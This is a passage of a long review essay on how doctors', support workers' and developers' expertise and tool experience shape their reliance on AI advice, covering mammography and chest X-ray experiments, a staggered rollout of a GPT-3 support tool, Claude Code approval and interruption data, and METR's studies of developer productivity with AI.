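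The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Without prompts, the strongest readers recalled 40 percent of the harder cancers and the others recalled 29 percent. With prompts, the strongest readers recalled only about 26 percent. They may have missed subtle cancers they would have found alone because they took the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

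Newer evidence supports this mechanism. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked less at those cases, and skill at interpreting a lesion helps little if the reader doesn't look at it for long enough.

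The claim that prompts harm the strongest readers in particular is weaker. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between strong and weak readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after seeing where the effects were largest. They also chose the six strongest readers partly by how many cancers each had found without prompts. Some of those six had probably been lucky, and would have found fewer cancers on a second reading even without the software. The researchers argue that this had little influence because overall skill correlated only weakly with the share of cancers found, but that doesn't rule out luck as part of the explanation.

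A later study of chest X-rays shows how misleading this kind of luck can be. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) first measured radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI on the same cases. For each extra point of error without AI, radiologists appeared to benefit about 0.36 points more from it, as if AI helped the weakest most. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

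### Planted errors and natural ones

Yu and colleagues also tested whether experience predicts who benefits from AI. They analysed data from 140 radiologists and 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that a patient had each of 15 conditions, such as a collapsed lung, sometimes with an AI's estimate and sometimes without. The researchers measured the benefit of AI as the reduction in the radiologists' error on a scale from 0 to 100.

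The effect on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. The researchers tried to predict it from whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in the chest or had used AI tools before. These factors did not predict the effect, either alone or together. When the researchers combined all three in a model, the radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points on average, and the rest gained 0.09.

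This result seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment because the two studies measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues planted serious errors in 30 percent of the main cases and analyzed those cases separately. Yu and colleagues used a real AI system that made its own mistakes, and averaged over all assessments. The AI's estimate was off by more than 80 points in only 371 of over 176,000 assessments, or about 0.2 percent. In those assessments, the AI increased radiologists' error by nearly 17 points, but they were so rare that a radiologist who was completely immune to such errors would lower their average error by less than 0.04 points. Even if veterans resisted the worst advice far better than beginners, the difference would barely affect the averages.

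A hospital deciding which doctors should get an AI system should care more about the average result over the cases they will see. If its main worry is what happens when the system fails, the results on the planted errors matter more.

Planted errors can also be unlike real ones. In the ear study they were on hard photographs, and in the skin study the wrong diagnosis was random. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane that used subtler errors, shifting 30 percent of the AI's BI-RADS suggestions by one category. The least experienced radiologists followed 41.7 percent of the shifted suggestions when they saw them before reading the mammogram, and the most experienced followed 30.0 percent. When they read the mammogram first, the rates were only slightly lower, at 38.3 and 28.3 percent. Each group had only two radiologists,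 so the comparison by experience is little more than anecdotal.

Natural errors in everyday use appear to do much less damage overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. Wrong advice may still have misled some mammogram readers, but the benefits of correct advice outweighed the harm. Sánchez treats the experiments on wrong advice as signs of possible harm, but not as proof of how large or lasting it is.

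### Groups, individuals and years of practice

Experience can affect how much doctors gain from AI on average and still be a poor guide to how much a particular doctor will gain. In the skin study, less experienced people tended to gain more, but the correlation between experience and benefit was only −0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation. If you picked two participants at random, the less experienced one would gain more about 56 percent of the time, assuming that both measures follow roughly normal distributions. A hospital that gave AI only to its junior doctors on this basis would do barely better than if it chose doctors at random.

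The chest X-ray study doesn't rule out a group effect of this size. The average benefit in each predicted group was uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a true difference of a few tenths of a point. For comparison, when Yu and colleagues divided radiologists by the benefit they had actually received, the two halves differed by 0.83 points.

We can learn even less about individuals from the mammogram experiment, because each radiologist saw only 12 wrong suggestions. A radiologist with a true accuracy of 20 percent on such cases would often score anywhere from 8 to 33 percent by chance. Chance could explain most of the variation among the least experienced radiologists.

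Another mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found that diagnostic error did not differ significantly by experience with mammography or with AI tools. Average errors were 0.05 for people with little experience of AI tools and 0.06 for people with more, while individual errors typically varied by more than 0.8. The averages are probably close to zero because overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis cancelled out, which would mean that both kinds of mistake were common.

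Years in practice are also only a rough measure of skill. In the ear study, students were right on 64 percent of photographs without help, while doctors with up to five years of experience were right on 61 percent. The students had recently finished a course on ear, nose and throat medicine, and a young doctor may examine few ears. Similarly, the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment had nearly three years of experience but only five months of reading mammograms. Everyone in the chest X-ray study was a radiologist, so even the less experienced half may have known enough to catch many errors.

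This may be why the largest differences appear when one group is almost new to the task. A radiologist with five months of mammography may not recognise a wrong category, while the difference between six and sixteen years of reading chest X-rays may matter much less. A better comparison would group doctors by their accuracy without AI on separate cases of the same kind.

These studies also provide little evidence about learning. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists got better at using the AI as they saw more patients, because the experiment mixed cases with and without AI in random order. The other studies compare accuracy with right and wrong advice but don't report how an individual's trust changed after each error. The veterans in the mammogram experiment may have become warier after the first few wrong suggestions, or they may have been as easy to mislead on the last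 mammogram as on the eleventh.

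## X-ray explanations for specialists and non-specialists

The mammogram experiments can't show what an explanation adds, because all the readers in each experiment saw the same kind of advice, whatever their experience. AI advice alone often helps less experienced readers most. According to *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, AI advice narrows the gap between them and experts without closing it. To test whether explanations narrow the gap further, researchers have to give both groups the same advice with and without an explanation, as Gaube and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

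### Arrows on a chest X-ray

For every case, the physicians read a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. In half the cases, the X-ray also had arrows pointing to the area that supposedly determined the diagnosis. About half the physicians believed the advice came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the rest believed it came from a radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. The analysis covers 222 physicians and six of the eight cases. It excludes one case because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and another because a technical problem hid the arrows.

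The arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and radiologists' by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have had little room to improve, or that they already knew where to look from the written findings. On the hardest case, the arrows also seemed to help radiologists a lot, which supports the first explanation.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy images, was 79.1 percent with an AI that gave no explanations and 83.8 percent with one that did. Specialists can therefore benefit from explanations when the task leaves them room to improve.

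Gaube and colleagues write twice that radiologists and non-radiologists performed equally or almost equally well, but the two statements refer to different comparisons. The first statement, in the results for individual cases, is that non-radiologists were "on par with experts" when both groups had arrows. It comes shortly after a comment on the hardest case, and it is unclear whether it refers to that case or to all six. It can't be true of the average score for advice labelled as AI, because radiologists with arrows scored 94.6 percent and non-radiologists with arrows scored 86.8 percent.

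The second statement compares non-radiologists who had arrows and the AI label with radiologists who scored 88.0 percent with neither. This suggests that well-presented advice could make up for some missing training, but it doesn't show that arrows removed the gap between the two groups.

It is fairer to compare how the same change in advice affects both groups. The AI label raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 4.22 points on average. Subtracting this and the effect of the arrows from 86.8 percent gives an accuracy of about 77 percent for non-radiologists who had neither the label nor the arrows.

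| | No arrows, human label | Arrows, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Non-radiologists' accuracy | about 77% | 86.8% |
| Gap | 11 points | 8 points |
| Non-radiologists' error rate divided by radiologists' | 1.9 | 2.4 |

With the better presentation, the gap between radiologists' and non-radiologists' error rates narrowed in percentage points. But the ratio of the two rates grew, because radiologists' errors fell by 55 percent and non-radiologists' by 43 percent.

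### Do the two effects differ?

The benefit of arrows was statistically significant for non-radiologists but not for radiologists. This difference in significance doesn't show that the effects differ. A proper test would check whether the difference between the effects, 5.66 − 3.41 = 2.25 points, is significant.

The p-values give a rough idea of how uncertain this difference is. They imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for the non-radiologists' improvement and 2.2 for the radiologists'. The standard error of the difference is then:

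√(2.8² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.5 points

The arrows could plausibly have helped non-radiologists anywhere from 5 points less to 9 points more than they helped radiologists. An experiment with this design would need about 4,000 physicians to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.25 points.

The paper's main statistical model can't be used to answer this question either. It includes a term for whether the effect of arrows differed between the AI label and the human label, but none for whether it differed between radiologists and non-radiologists.

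In the model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the advice was labelled as human, but only by about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) when it was labelled as AI. This difference may be due to chance (p = 0.139), but the evidence for arrows is stronger for physicians who thought they were reading a colleague's advice, so the result should be applied to AI with some caution.

### The same cases with wrong advice

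All the advice in this experiment was correct, so arrows that only made physicians more willing to agree with it would have raised accuracy as much as arrows that helped them understand the image.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used the same eight cases without arrows. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's other results.

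| | Radiologists | Non-radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed both wrong-advice cases correctly | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Diagnosed one correctly | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Diagnosed neither correctly | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Average accuracy with wrong advice | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Average accuracy with correct advice | 90.5% | 75.3% |

Radiologists were more accurate than non-radiologists, by about 15 points when the advice was correct and 13 when it was wrong. But their accuracy was 40 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, compared with 38 points lower for non-radiologists. As in the mammogram experiment, nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so we can't tell how many right answers the wrong advice changed.

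The groups differed more in how they rated the advice. On a seven-point scale that combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the adviser again, radiologists rated wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than correct advice, while non-radiologists rated it only 0.4 points lower. In the insect study, too, people who knew the subject reacted more strongly to errors. In the X-ray study, though, many radiologists still gave a wrong diagnosis.

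Comparing the 2021 and 2023 experiments also gives a hint about learning. In both, physicians rated correct advice without arrows. Their ratings were 4.96 in 2021 and 5.28 in 2023 when they thought the advice came from an AI, and 5.28 and 5.26 when they thought it came from a human. The physicians in 2021 had also received two pieces of wrong advice, which may have lowered their opinion of the AI's correct advice but not of the human's. However, these were separate samples recruited two years apart, and the comparison combines radiologists with other physicians.

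### Boxes and comparison images

In 2022, a third experiment with the same cases included both explanations and wrong advice. Its 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians used a simulated assistant called ChestAId. Three-quarters of them were residents. They looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which was correct for six cases and wrong for two. ChestAId also displayed a confidence level between 65 and 94 percent.

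Half of the physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition to compare with the patient's. No physicians saw advice without an explanation, but the 2021 experiment offers a rough comparison.

| | No explanation (2021) | Comparison image (2022) | Box (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 83% | 85% | 93% |
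| Accuracy with wrong advice | 44% | 26% | 24% |

When the advice was wrong, physicians who received explanations did much worse than those who didn't. If the explanations caused this, they made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct. But the two experiments had different physicians, and ChestAId's confidence levels may also have made its wrong advice more convincing.

The evidence comparing boxes with comparison images is stronger, because physicians were randomly assigned to see one or the other. When the advice was correct, boxes led to higher accuracy. Physicians also agreed with advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. A box can help with a fractured rib, for example, because the difficulty is finding the fracture. When the advice was correct, 64 percent of physicians who saw a box diagnosed the fracture, compared with 46 percent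 of those who saw a typical fracture on someone else's X-ray.

Boxes improved accuracy by 7.5 points over comparison images when the advice was correct and reduced it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong. At face value, these figures imply that boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses as long as the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. The loss on wrong advice is uncertain, though, and could be about 11 points. The AI would then have to be right about 59 percent of the time for boxes to be the better choice, and more often if following wrong advice did more harm than rejecting correct advice.

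This experiment also directly tested whether the explanation's effect depended on expertise, at least for correct advice. The table shows how much the odds of a correct diagnosis rose when physicians saw a box instead of a comparison image.

| ChestAId's confidence | Radiologists | Non-radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Low (65–79%) | 3.1 times | 1.1 times |
| High (80–94%) | 1.8 times | 5.1 times |

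Only the 3.1 and the 5.1 are statistically significant. Relative to comparison images, boxes seem to have helped non-radiologists catch up when ChestAId was confident, and to have helped radiologists more when it was unconfident. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists found confident advice with a box especially convincing, while radiologists were especially sceptical of unconfident advice with a comparison image.

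Another possible reason is that the researchers, to imitate a real system, drew precise boxes for high-confidence advice and looser ones for low-confidence advice. A non-radiologist may need a precise box to find the problem, while a radiologist may need only a rough one. The experiment can't separate the effect of the stated confidence from the effect of the box's precision.

The results for wrong advice don't show whether boxes affected the two groups differently. Radiologists were better at telling good advice from bad. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points among the non-specialists. The type of explanation had no clear effect on these ratings, even though it affected the diagnoses. Asking physicians which explanation they find useful may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

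*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations that highlight part of an image often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Example-based explanations had better results in several studies, unlike the comparison images in the ChestAId experiment.

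Written explanations also differ in their effects. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 experiment with language models, reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Heatmaps from an unreliable AI

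The boxes and arrows in these experiments came from experts who knew what the image showed. A real AI system usually produces a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced its answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested heatmaps from a system that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. It gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3 percent confidence.

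The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-ray images, and some also interpret them. Each participant received three randomly chosen examinations of an arm or hand. For each image, they decided whether it showed an abnormality, saw the heatmap and decided again. After the last image in each examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, then gave a final answer.

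| | Before AI | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right: students | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| AI right: radiographers | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Gap | 6.2 points | 11.8 points | 7.9 points |
| AI wrong: students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong: radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Gap | 9.6 points | 12.2 points | 14.9 points |

When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. The heatmap alone accounted for more than half of each fall. It also lowered students' accuracy when the AI was right, perhaps because it showed which parts of the image the AI had focused on but not its diagnosis. Students reported changing their minds after 33 percent of diagnoses, and radiographers after 19 percent. Yet radiographers improved slightly more when the AI was right, so changing their minds less often didn't stop them from benefiting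 from good advice.

These differences are less certain than they appear in the table. None of the differences in accuracy between students and radiographers was statistically significant. The percentages are averages across examinations, and some examinations had very few readers. If we count every decision equally, the fall after wrong advice is 6.4 points among students and 4.1 among radiographers, so most of the difference between the groups disappears.

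The last column also measures more than the effect of the diagnosis. Participants made their earlier decisions about single images, but they saw the whole examination again before the diagnosis. Some of the improvement when the AI was right may come from that second look. Participants always saw the heatmap first, so the experiment can't show how they would have responded to the diagnosis alone. Many also used a phone or a home computer, which may help explain why accuracy was so low.

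Rainey and colleagues measured trust repeatedly, which few of the medical experiments did. On a scale from 0 to 5, trust fell by 0.7 points in both groups, from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, although nobody told them which diagnoses were wrong. Rainey and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI was unreliable.

That may be true, but three examinations give people little to learn from. With random selection from these 21 examinations, about one participant in six would see no wrong diagnoses, and about one in 16 would see only wrong ones. If participants were responding to errors, those who saw more of them should have lost more trust, but the published averages don't show whether they did. Participants gave their first rating before seeing the system, so their trust may have fallen partly because they started with a general optimism about AI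 that any real product would have disappointed. Sixteen of the 94 participants were also missing from the final ratings. If the most impatient or sceptical people left early, trust among those who started may have fallen further than the averages suggest.

### Predicting how a cancer will respond

Marks on an image help people find something already there, whereas *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) tested charts that explained predictions about the future. Ten lung cancer specialists and 10 non-specialists, who were general oncologists or residents, predicted whether immunotherapy would keep patients' lung cancer from progressing. Each physician judged 10 patients, first from the medical information and then with the AI's prediction and charts. The charts showed how strongly each factor, such as spread to the liver, had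 raised or lowered the prediction.

With the AI's help, specialists correctly identified 83 percent of the patients whose cancer the treatment controlled, up from 68 percent. Non-specialists improved from 77 to 90 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly at either stage.

The overall accuracy of the 20 physicians rose from 57 to 65 percent. However, treatment had controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients, so a physician who always predicted success would also have been right 65 percent of the time. Before seeing the AI's prediction, the physicians had predicted success for 72 percent of the patients who benefited and, by calculation, about 71 percent of those who did not, so they could hardly tell the two groups apart. The specialists' training therefore may not have given them much of an advantage on this task.

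Agreement between specialists and non-specialists rose from 0.11 to 0.48 after they saw the AI's prediction, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a form of equalising, but two people who follow the same adviser will agree more even if the adviser is useless.

Specialists followed 72.2 percent of the AI's wrong suggestions and non-specialists 63.6 percent, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. But each group made only 100 assessments, and even if the AI had been wrong in half of them, chance could easily have produced a difference this large.

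The physicians always saw the explanatory charts together with the prediction, so the study can't show whether the charts helped, made no difference or reduced the benefit of the prediction.

### Advice with and without marks on head scans

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, used a design that can separate the two. Their 125 participants were radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from 10 countries. They looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans, reviewing every scan on three separate occasions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with both the prediction and marks on the scan.

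The marks reduced under-reliance and improved diagnoses, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. People had tended to reject correct advice when they were unsure of their own judgement, and the marks may have given them something specific to check. Under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance in this experiment, but that depends partly on how often the AI is right. If it is right nine times out of ten, users have nine times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice.

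Novices in particular found the marks useful. But the ChestAId results suggest that this is weak evidence that novices benefited more, since physicians' usefulness ratings did not reflect which explanation helped them more.

### Whether the gap narrowed

When the advice was right, marks on the image may have narrowed the gap in accuracy between specialists and non-specialists. The best estimate of the narrowing from the experiment with arrows is about 2 percentage points, but the results are also consistent with no narrowing or some widening. The ChestAId results suggest that precise marks on confident advice help non-specialists most, while the early heatmaps in the radiography study widened the gap.

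There is no good evidence that explanations narrowed the gap between specialists and non-specialists when the advice was wrong. In the radiography study the gap grew from 9.6 points to 12.2 after the heatmaps and to 14.9 after the diagnoses, though with so few decisions this could be chance. A wider gap would make sense, because an arrow can show non-specialists where to look, but they lack the training to recognise that the "nodule" there is only two overlapping ribs.

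## Customer support and coding over months of use

Most of the experiments so far lasted no more than a few hours. People at work may use the same AI system for months, gaining domain expertise and experience with the tool at the same time. The two are easiest to separate when a company gives a new tool to both recent hires and long-serving staff, because these groups differ greatly in their knowledge of the job but have equally little experience with the tool.

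In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells software to small businesses. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat. An AI tool built on the language model GPT-3 suggested replies during the conversation and linked to the company's technical documents. The worker could copy, edit or ignore the suggestions, which no one else saw.

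### A staggered rollout

The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session. Only two people ran these sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of places, so colleagues on the same team got the tool in different months. In the average team, the share of workers with access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent in January 2021.

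This allowed the researchers to compare workers who had just got the tool with workers who were still waiting for it:

effect = change among workers who got the tool − change among workers who did not

Suppose one group goes from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved chats per hour after getting the tool, while a group without it goes from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, 0.3 chats per hour. The actual estimate was also 0.3, an increase of 15 percent.

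Managers chose who got the tool first, so access was not randomised. Workers who eventually got it had resolved 2.0 chats per hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 among those who never did. Comparing each worker with their own past removes such lasting differences, but managers might also have picked people who were about to improve. An earlier pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random to get the tool, gave similar results. However, the researchers had no records of the pilot's control group, so they compared the workers who got the tool with all the others who did not have it.

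### How often workers followed the suggestions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the AI's suggestions that a worker adopted, either by copying the text or by typing something very similar. Workers adopted 38 percent on average.

| | Newer workers | Longest-serving workers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions followed at first | 37% (under 3 months in the job) | 30% (over a year) |
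| Suggestions followed after five months | About the same as the other group | About the same as the other group |
| Effect on chats resolved per hour | +0.7 (under 1 month) | None (over a year) |
| Effect on resolution rate and customer satisfaction | Better | Slightly worse |

Nobody had used the tool before, so the initial gap of 7 points reflects time in the job. Both groups then followed more suggestions, but the long-serving workers' rate rose faster and caught up within five months. The researchers found the same pattern within individual workers, so sceptical workers leaving can't be the only explanation.

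The newer workers were also learning the job during this time. Someone who got the tool after two months on the job had seven months of job experience by the end. These workers came to follow more of the tool's suggestions, whereas we might expect them to follow fewer if growing domain expertise had made them more sceptical. Experience with the tool therefore seems to have mattered more than the expertise they gained, though improvements to the tool could have had the same effect.

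Workers' reliance on the tool was related less to their skill than to their time in the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, and found that the strongest and weakest followed suggestions at similar rates. Yet with the tool, the weakest fifth resolved 36 percent more chats per hour, while the strongest fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly.

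### Why following more advice is not better calibration

The share of suggestions a worker follows doesn't show whether they follow the right ones. Suppose 60 of 100 suggestions are better than what a worker would have written. At first, the worker follows 30, including 24 of the better ones. Five months later, the worker follows 40. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | At first | Ten more good ones | Ten more bad ones |
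|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions followed | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 57% | 40% |
| Correct rejection rate | 85% | 85% | 60% |

The company's records would look the same in both cases. Workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25 percent in productivity, compared with 10 percent for those who followed the fewest, which is some evidence for the better case. But the first group may have followed more suggestions because they had more to gain.

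The evidence suggests that the strongest workers over-relied on the AI. They increased their use of its suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though their quality fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these workers may have accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves. That could have been sensible for the worker, if not for the customer, because some bonuses depended on how many chats a worker handled per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of pay.

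Support workers at the Chinese company Alibaba also rated an AI's speed above its quality in a survey reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). About 77 percent agreed that its suggestions made them faster, while 64 percent agreed that the suggestions were good. These ratings measure trust, but a worker may still follow a mediocre suggestion to save time.

Another weakness of the reliance measure is that it counts typing something very similar to a suggestion as following it, even if the worker would have written the same thing anyway, which becomes more likely as workers learn from the tool. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, workers who had used the tool for about three months still finished chats faster than before they had it. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month but not among those who had followed few. Some of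 the apparent rise in reliance could therefore come from workers learning to write like the AI.

The difference between those two groups also suggests how distrust can last. Workers get outcome feedback on a suggestion only if they follow it and see how the customer reacts, so those who ignore a suggestion never find out whether it would have worked. Still, the third of workers who began with the lowest rates of following suggestions, under 20 percent, raised them by more than half in five months. They were apparently still trying enough suggestions to change their minds.

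### From approving each step to watching the agent

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands as well as suggesting text, so users have more ways to show trust in them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

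| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Automatic approval and interruption can both become more common as users change how they supervise an agent, even though the first suggests more trust and the second less. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one when the agent asks for permission. With automatic approval, the agent doesn't ask, so the user has to watch it and interrupt when something goes wrong.

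The shift toward automatic approval could explain the whole increase in interruptions only if users interrupted about 1 percent of turns when approving by hand and 21 percent when approving automatically. The average would then rise from 5 to 9 percent as automatic approval went from 20 to 40 percent of use. This calculation is rough because Anthropic counted approvals by session and interruptions by turn. If the true difference is smaller, experienced users must also interrupt more often for other reasons, such as harder tasks or a better sense of when something is going wrong.

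Users interrupt for reasons other than errors, so the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors they caught, either. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In about 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 percent, users had enough help to continue by themselves. The data therefore show that experienced users stayed involved, but not that they had become better at telling good work from bad.

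### Do the data follow the same people?

Anthropic grouped the activity of everyone who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. It didn't follow a fixed group of users from their first session to their 750th, so people who gave up after 30 sessions appear in the figures only among the newer users.

The same increase could occur even if nobody changed their behavior, if people who approve automatically are more likely to keep using the tool. Suppose 100 people start using it, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If all 20 automatic approvers reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, the share using automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 percent. Anthropic describes the trend as trust building gradually, which is plausible, but the figures can't distinguish that from this kind of selection. Users may also have needed time to discover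 the setting.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids part of this problem by following the same people over time. It covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and report that approval rose and scrutiny declined from the first half to the second. Differences between reviewers can't explain this, because everyone contributes to both halves.

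The reviewers may have become careless, as the word "habituation" suggests. They may also have learned which agents were reliable, or the agents' code may have improved over the seven months of data. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how much of the approved code was bad.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a problem Anthropic calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accepted 97 percent of permission requests. A high rate is appropriate if nearly all requests are harmless, and it doesn't show whether the few that users refused were the dangerous ones. Auto mode, which lets the agent continue without a person approving each step, is now the default on several plans. A new user who never approves anything by hand may simply have kept the default,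 so automatic approval is a poorer sign of trust than it was in early 2026.

### Knowledge of the task

The data on approvals track users' experience with the tool. A second Anthropic report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), instead tracks domain expertise, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. An accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a script must apply could count as an expert, while a senior engineer learning a new programming language could count as a beginner.

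Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Each expert instruction set off about 12 actions, versus five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

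This suggests that domain expertise helps people recover from an agent's errors, which also gives them more chances to learn what the agent can do. A novice who gives up may never find out whether the agent or the instruction was at fault. But the ratings are partly circular, because Claude rated users as more expert if they tended to correct it and less expert if it tended to correct them. It also judged success from the same transcript, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice.

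The report also can't show how people learned. It covers an average of only 1.7 sessions per person, and its comparisons don't separate users by how long they had used Claude Code. Experts in the task may also have had more experience with the tool.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of expertise depends on the kind of help. In trials with 4,867 software developers, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt a tool that completed code as they typed, and gained more from it. The economist Suproteem Sarkar found a different pattern in a study of people using agents in Cursor, a code editor. According to a summary in RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an extra 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6 percent higher rate of accepting the agent's code.

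Experienced developers don't necessarily trust agents more. Schulz, who describes the study for Cursor, notes that acceptance depends on how well the code matches what the user wanted and how good it has to be for the user to accept it. Experienced developers also wrote more plans before coding. They may accept more of the agent's code because their instructions lead to better code, even if their standards are higher.

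### Experienced developers who misjudged the benefit

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether experienced developers could judge how much AI helped them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one.

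| Effect of AI on the time a task took | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The plausible range for the measured slowdown was wide, from 2 to 39 percent. But the developers' beliefs had barely changed after many hours of use. They accepted less than 44 percent of the code the AI generated, and three-quarters said they read every line, so they did not trust it blindly.

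The developers misjudged time: they could test the code and get comments from reviewers, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who believes that AI saves 20 percent of the time will conclude that the task would have taken 149 minutes without it, and nothing in the finished code will contradict this. Outcome feedback can therefore teach people how often an AI is right without teaching them whether it is worth using.

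The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, perhaps because they needed less help. Tool experience made no clear difference during the first 50 hours with Cursor, the main tool in the study. The one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI, but one case is too few to show that practice was the reason.

### What METR found later

These results come from developers using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. They took the new developers 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

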